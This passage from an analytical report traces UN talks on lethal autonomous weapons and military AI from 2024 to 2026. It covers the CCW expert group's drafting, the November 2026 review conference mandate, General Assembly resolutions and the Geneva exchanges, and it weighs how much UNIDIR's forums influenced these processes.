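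Informal consultations opened in New York on 12 May 2025. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* had sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, the same five headings under which the Assembly had requested views in 2023. The GGE's chair gave a briefing, and another session introduced Guterres's report. The documents show that the Assembly's request led to this report, which suggested consultations, and that delegates then met to discuss it. They show no comparable link between the dialogue and these talks.

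The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also briefed delegates during the First Committee's session in October 2025. He encouraged all states, including those that had not joined the CCW, to help shape the rules, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

A year later, on 29 October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and nine states abstained. The quoted wording left open whether the instrument would be binding, so a vote for the resolution was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. When the CCW's parties met three weeks later, the campaign's own count of states supporting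 a binding instrument was 98.

### The expert group's draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* explains that the GGE's mandate in these years was to consider and formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. An element might be a definition, a prohibition or a testing requirement. Because the mandate left the instrument's nature open, the same elements could end up in a treaty or a voluntary code. This allowed opponents of a treaty to help draft the contents, but it postponed the main disagreement until the 2026 review conference, when the group's report was due.

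The group met for ten days in 2025 and another ten in 2026, according to UNODA. Its chair, In den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a first version from November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. He was still revising the opening section, Box I, in the last of those sessions. He also circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase broad enough to apply to both a missile battery at sea and a drone over a town.

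In January 2026, the chair also held an online meeting to brief observers, including campaign groups and states outside the CCW, on his latest changes (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By March he was calling progress urgent, according to Le Poidevin (2026).

The group adopted its report in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the report "heavily watered-down" and described the United States and Russia as chipping away at the text. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, so his wording calls for some caution. Still, the two governments had by then made clear that they wanted open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

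### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the GGE's mandate. They had two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

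Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Support for a treaty was still broad. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) gave a figure of around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

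The rest of the week went into a few words. The talks were closed, and the fullest account of the drafts is Løvold's, summarised here:

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | negotiate | a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
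| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate, by consensus | an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | elaborate, by consensus | an instrument |

The GGE's existing mandate was already to "consider and formulate", so anyone who preferred those verbs was in effect asking to continue it. "Framework protocol" was a proposed compromise, but nobody seemed to know what it meant or how it would fit into a convention that is already a framework for protocols. Overnight, the treaty's supporters gave up the promise of a protocol. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped from the text.

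Delegates told Løvold that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This informal account is hard to check, since a lack of instructions is also a convenient excuse. The change of verb from "negotiate" to "elaborate" is well established. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the first word and the parties had settled on the second.

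The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The parties left the instrument's legal status open. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the regulations countries suggest could be legally binding or optional.

### Progress or an empty agreement?

Thöni called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results". In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu also spoke of a significant achievement but was more guarded. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that she acknowledged a "glass half full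 or half empty", given Guterres's hope for a binding deal that year.

Campaigners sharply criticised the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which advocates controls on AI weapons, said that the consensus rule had produced "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch argued that the technology was developing faster than the negotiations. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

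The wording of successive mandates gives Thöni some support. In 2021 the parties told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures". After 2023 its task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to elaborate an instrument. Progress has been slow, but governments will find it harder to argue in 2028 that no document was ever intended.

The campaigners have the better case, though, on the question that divided the conference. The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to binding rules, and the conference ended without one. Either country, or any of the CCW's other 126 parties, can still block a protocol in 2028. Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons can be forbidden and which can be regulated. This is the two-tier approach, but according to Løvold, the parties removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions from the mandate about an hour before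 the end.

Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Treaty supporters could then adopt prohibitions by majority, probably without the United States, Russia or Israel. The value of such a treaty would depend on how much it could influence states that refuse to join. Supporters and opponents of the idea disagree more about this than about the weapons themselves.

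### Could expert advice have helped?

UNIDIR has worked with the GGE much more directly outside the dialogue than through it. It has briefed delegations, published a paper comparing states' proposals, and run table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an invented scenario step by step. A delegate from a small mission can use the paper to see where rival proposals overlap, and two governments can discover during an exercise that they mean different things by "human control".

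It is harder to establish what delegations did with this help. UNIDIR's director credited its AI studies with helping the GGE in 2023, but the director is not a neutral judge. It would be stronger evidence if a delegation had cited the comparison paper when proposing a change to the rolling text. For now, UNIDIR's direct work is a more plausible source of influence than the dialogue because it dealt with the GGE's own subject and reached the people drafting the text, but this doesn't show that it had an effect.

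The dialogue had less opportunity to influence the GGE's text and is unlikely to explain anything in it. UNIDIR has never devoted an edition to autonomous weapons. The June 2023 edition covered them among many other topics, but it took place before the rolling text existed. The November 2026 edition, held in the same month as the review conference, was about the electromagnetic spectrum.

A better-targeted forum might have narrowed some of the disagreements. Engineers and military lawyers can change minds on questions such as whether an old missile defence system belongs in the definition, or what an operator must know before launching a weapon. Some governments had told Guterres that they wanted a shared understanding of existing law before considering a new instrument, and expert work could provide that understanding. Lengthy discussion among experts and officials has had results, since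 states credited the GGE with the 11 principles and with growing agreement on the two-tier approach.

It seems much less likely that any such forum could have changed the outcome on 21 November. By then the dispute was over whether to commit to negotiations, and a good briefing can't persuade a delegation to agree when it has no authority to do so. The decision was up to the governments in Moscow and Washington, which wanted to stay free to develop these weapons. Expert advice might change that preference over several years, for instance by convincing a defence ministry that its rivals' unregulated weapons threaten it more than a treaty would restrict its own. But further expert discussion also suits a government that wants to delay, and the United States and Russia had asked for open-ended discussion.

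## Military AI beyond autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The GGE deals only with autonomous weapons, which leaves out most of what armed forces do with AI. The Netherlands and South Korea brought the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly in autumn 2024, weeks after South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul. The First Committee adopted their draft on 6 November, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239. *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (Bos, 2024) quotes the Dutch government as wanting "better global agreements on the military use of AI".

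*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms in its first paragraph that international law applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. States did not have to agree on which matters those were, which probably made the paragraph easier to accept. According to UNIDIR, the UN General Assembly also called for submissions from states and others on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for peace and security.

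### Why the sponsors wanted a separate process

UNIDIR calls autonomous weapons "a very specific subset of military AI" and has described 18 uses of AI in defence outside weapon systems. The CCW's parties could have widened the GGE's mandate to cover such uses, but only by consensus. About a third of UN members would have had no vote on the change, because the CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members.

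The sponsors' conduct fits these reasons. In *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement to the First Committee, the Netherlands praised the commitment of the CCW's parties to progress in the GGE, then addressed military AI as a separate subject with its own resolution. The Netherlands had more reason than most to avoid a dispute over venues, because its ambassador chaired the GGE and Russia had already complained that Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons undermined the CCW.

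Discussing autonomous weapons and military AI separately has drawbacks, though. A drone that finds its targets by image recognition belongs to both subjects, so governments may end up discussing human control twice, in forums with different members and rules. A government that wants to delay can also cite each forum as a reason not to act in the other.

### From written views to a meeting

Guterres published the report that followed, A/80/78, in June 2025. It was the first report by a Secretary-General on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. The report also covers how AI interacts with other technologies, including cyber tools, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons.

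UNIDIR had a small part in this stage. As a follow-up to the resolution, it published a briefing note for states with background, points to consider and a reading list that drew on its own research. The note is evidence only that UNIDIR offered help with the UN process.

The Dutch delegation then proposed a three-day informal exchange of views in 2026, with the report as its basis. The First Committee approved the idea on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 that December. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the results for this and two related texts from the same meeting:

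| Subject | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | convened a three-day exchange of views | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | urged CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | demanded that humans keep control and oversight | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs gives two dates for the adoption, 1 December on its page for the 2026 meeting and 5 December in its invitation to governments (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026). The earlier date is more likely to be correct because UN documents also carry a distribution date, often some days after the vote, which is easy to mistake for the adoption date.

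The text on an exchange of views, which required the least of governments, had the widest support. France and the UK, for example, did not oppose it, though they voted against the demand on nuclear command. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the exchange of views.

The American vote was a reversal, since the US had supported the 2024 resolution. According to Klare, the delegation said the text risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Three days of talks fall far short of that. But the US was objecting to the direction of the process, and the sponsors have asked for a little more each year, though they haven't asked for an obligation on any government.

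Two paragraphs of resolution 80/58 set up the meeting. In them, the Assembly told its disarmament office to support the exchanges and write a factual summary for the First Committee, and opened the exchanges to international organisations, the Red Cross, academia, civil society and industry. Neither paragraph mentions UNIDIR or the dialogue.

### Three days in Geneva, June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Michael Klare, who covers military AI for the Arms Control Association, called them the first of their kind under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

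The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sets out an agenda of 13 sessions. After opening remarks, delegates first discussed terminology, including what "military domain" means and how AI safety differs from AI security. The next three sessions covered the life cycle of a military system, from decisions made before its design, through testing, purchase and use, to its removal from service.

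Speakers at the 2022 dialogue had pointed out that different people make the decisions at each stage. Suppose an army wants a program that ranks possible targets. Its developers choose its training images, and testers decide how many errors are tolerable. A ministry then decides whether to buy it, and a commander decides how long an officer gets to check each suggestion. Years later, someone has to judge whether the program still works against an enemy that has changed its equipment. A rule that required only "human approval" would apply to the officer but not to the others making these decisions.

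The speakers included researchers from Tsinghua University and the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, a Red Cross lawyer, a Kenyan defence official, Michael Karimian of Microsoft, and staff of the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge. UNIDIR had been gathering a similar mix of people at the dialogue since 2019, but now the Assembly had convened them and states were to receive a summary.

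The United States did not attend. Its absence mattered more because participants discussed the Maven system, which, according to Klare, US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants warned, as speakers at the 2022 dialogue had, that faster decisions raise the risk of escalation, and they feared more civilian deaths. Many speakers also said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

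Proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, but they agreed on little else. The meeting had no mandate to adopt anything. The range of proposals suggests that governments disagree about both what they want from rules on military AI and where to discuss them.

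The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, saw a chance to bring the scattered initiatives together in one forum open to every state. They thought this would be difficult because so many initiatives already existed and the great powers were reluctant to develop norms together.

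The First Committee took a step in that direction on 30 October 2026, when 171 states voted for a third Dutch and South Korean resolution. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The website tags the article with UNIDIR's name, so the institute may have some part in the plan. A "structured dialogue" sounds more organised than another open exchange of views, but the phrase doesn't imply a negotiation.

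### Did the idea come from the dialogue?

These talks clearly resembled the last panel of the June 2023 dialogue, where UNIDIR asked officials whether states needed a mechanism for regular dialogue on military AI. At the twelfth session of the 2026 exchanges, delegates considered whether there was "an ideal format" for further discussions and the pros and cons of the options. Nakamitsu spoke on both occasions, as did Dutch and South Korean officials. By October 2026, the First Committee had voted for something close to what the 2023 panel had discussed.

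The two governments' own summits explain this sequence at least as well. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* (2024) traces the first resolution to the REAIM conferences of 2023 and 2024. The 2023 conference produced a call for more dialogue on military AI four months before the panel met.

The two governments also kept using REAIM to reach the UN. A commission that grew out of the summits spent 18 months on a report about governing military AI, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it in September 2025 at a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea. HCSS (2025), the Dutch research centre that served as the commission's secretariat, then advertised an event alongside the First Committee in October. The dialogue had no comparable route into the Assembly. The Netherlands and South Korea would very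 likely have written the same resolutions without the 2023 panel, though it may have helped them learn how the United States and others would react.

The case for UNIDIR's influence is stronger, partly because it also worked on REAIM. It published the results of five regional consultations held in 2024 ahead of the Seoul summit, so some of its ideas could have reached the sponsors that way.

Two UNIDIR researchers were also on the agenda of the June exchanges. Yasmin Afina was one of three speakers on current trends, and Giacomo Persi Paoli was the only speaker listed to introduce the session on existing and emerging proposals for norms. A sole introducer can choose which proposals to mention and how to group them, and a small delegation without its own specialists may well adopt that grouping. But the session was scheduled for one hour, larger delegations arrived with instructions, and a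 briefing was unlikely to change Russia's position on binding measures.

Persi Paoli heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which organises the dialogue and produces most of the institute's research on military AI. The research is a more obvious reason to invite him than the dialogue, so his invitation was not necessarily a result of the conference.

### UNIDIR's newer forums on AI

By the time the Assembly took up military AI, UNIDIR had begun creating separate forums on the subject. In March 2024, UNIDIR set up the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft and other partners. Afina said at a session covered by Digital Watch that RAISE aimed to start conversations where none existed, with experts from China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom as well as Namibia, Ecuador, Kenya and India. Jingjie He, a Chinese participant, warned at the same session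 that forums like RAISE had trouble finding funding.

RAISE led to the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in March 2025, which UNIDIR also ran with Microsoft. The two-day conference drew nearly 500 participants, far fewer than the 2,000 or more who had followed the 2023 dialogue in person or online, but it was closer to the UN's formal work. UNIDIR presented it as support for the efforts states had begun with their resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, and Nakamitsu read out a message from Guterres at the opening.

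The largest of these projects is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a "global, permanent platform" on a page published on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all given it money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

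The United States voted against the exchanges and stayed away from them, but it helped to pay for a UN centre on the same subject. A research platform can't put a resolution to a vote or draft a treaty, so a government can fund it and hear what its rivals think without giving anything up. That makes the centre a good place to bring the great powers together, but it also makes their support for the centre a poor guide to whether they would accept rules.

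In October 2026, Geiss announced that the centre would launch a new forum on the 22nd to bring together people "from every relevant sector and all over the world". ABC News called it the first international forum for key players on the issue, although REAIM and the June exchanges came earlier. It also found Geiss vague about what the forum would do. The centre's other plans were more specific and include a project on armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI for planning and logistics.

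Another is a set of guidelines for companies that design and supply military AI, based on the idea that a company's early choices determine whether a system is reliable and whether an army can use it lawfully. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the guidelines practical and voluntary, and the institute was still consulting defence firms, software developers and investors about them in October. The guidelines might improve the conduct of companies that already want to behave well, but a company can ignore them without penalty, which is also the main weakness of the "Responsible AI" programmes presented at the 2022 dialogue.

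### What the dialogue did instead

The Innovations Dialogue moved from AI to other subjects. UNIDIR (2026) lists its themes as quantum technologies on 22 November 2024, neurotechnologies on 24 November 2025 and disruption of the electromagnetic spectrum on 11 November 2026. The 2026 theme covers interference with the signals that radios, radars and satellites depend on.

Digital Watch's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2025) describes a programme of four panels, on the state of the science, its risks, its military uses and its governance. Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab was due to demonstrate a drone flight controlled through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. As in 2019, the organisers wanted to give diplomats a basic understanding of a technology before they had to take positions on it.

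The dialogue may have done its early work on AI. UNIDIR says the conference should identify security implications "before they become established challenges", and military AI was on the General Assembly's agenda from late 2024. The dialogue had also moved on from the life sciences and deepfakes after one edition each, so its two consecutive years on AI were the exception.

The other reading is that UNIDIR's newer forums displaced the dialogue. RAISE began eight months before the quantum edition, and UNIDIR called the 2025 AI conference a "flagship event", the same label it gives the dialogue. The dialogue kept its backers, since Microsoft and the Netherlands both co-sponsored the neurotechnology edition.

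Both readings are probably right about the timing. AI had become too large a subject for one day a year, and UNIDIR had good reason to give it its own forum and keep the dialogue for newer technologies. There is less evidence that the two AI editions laid the groundwork for what followed. In its account of the 2025 conference, UNIDIR recommends six publications that support states' work on AI, including one on the first meeting of RAISE and one on the consultations before the Seoul summit, but not the report of the 2022 dialogue.
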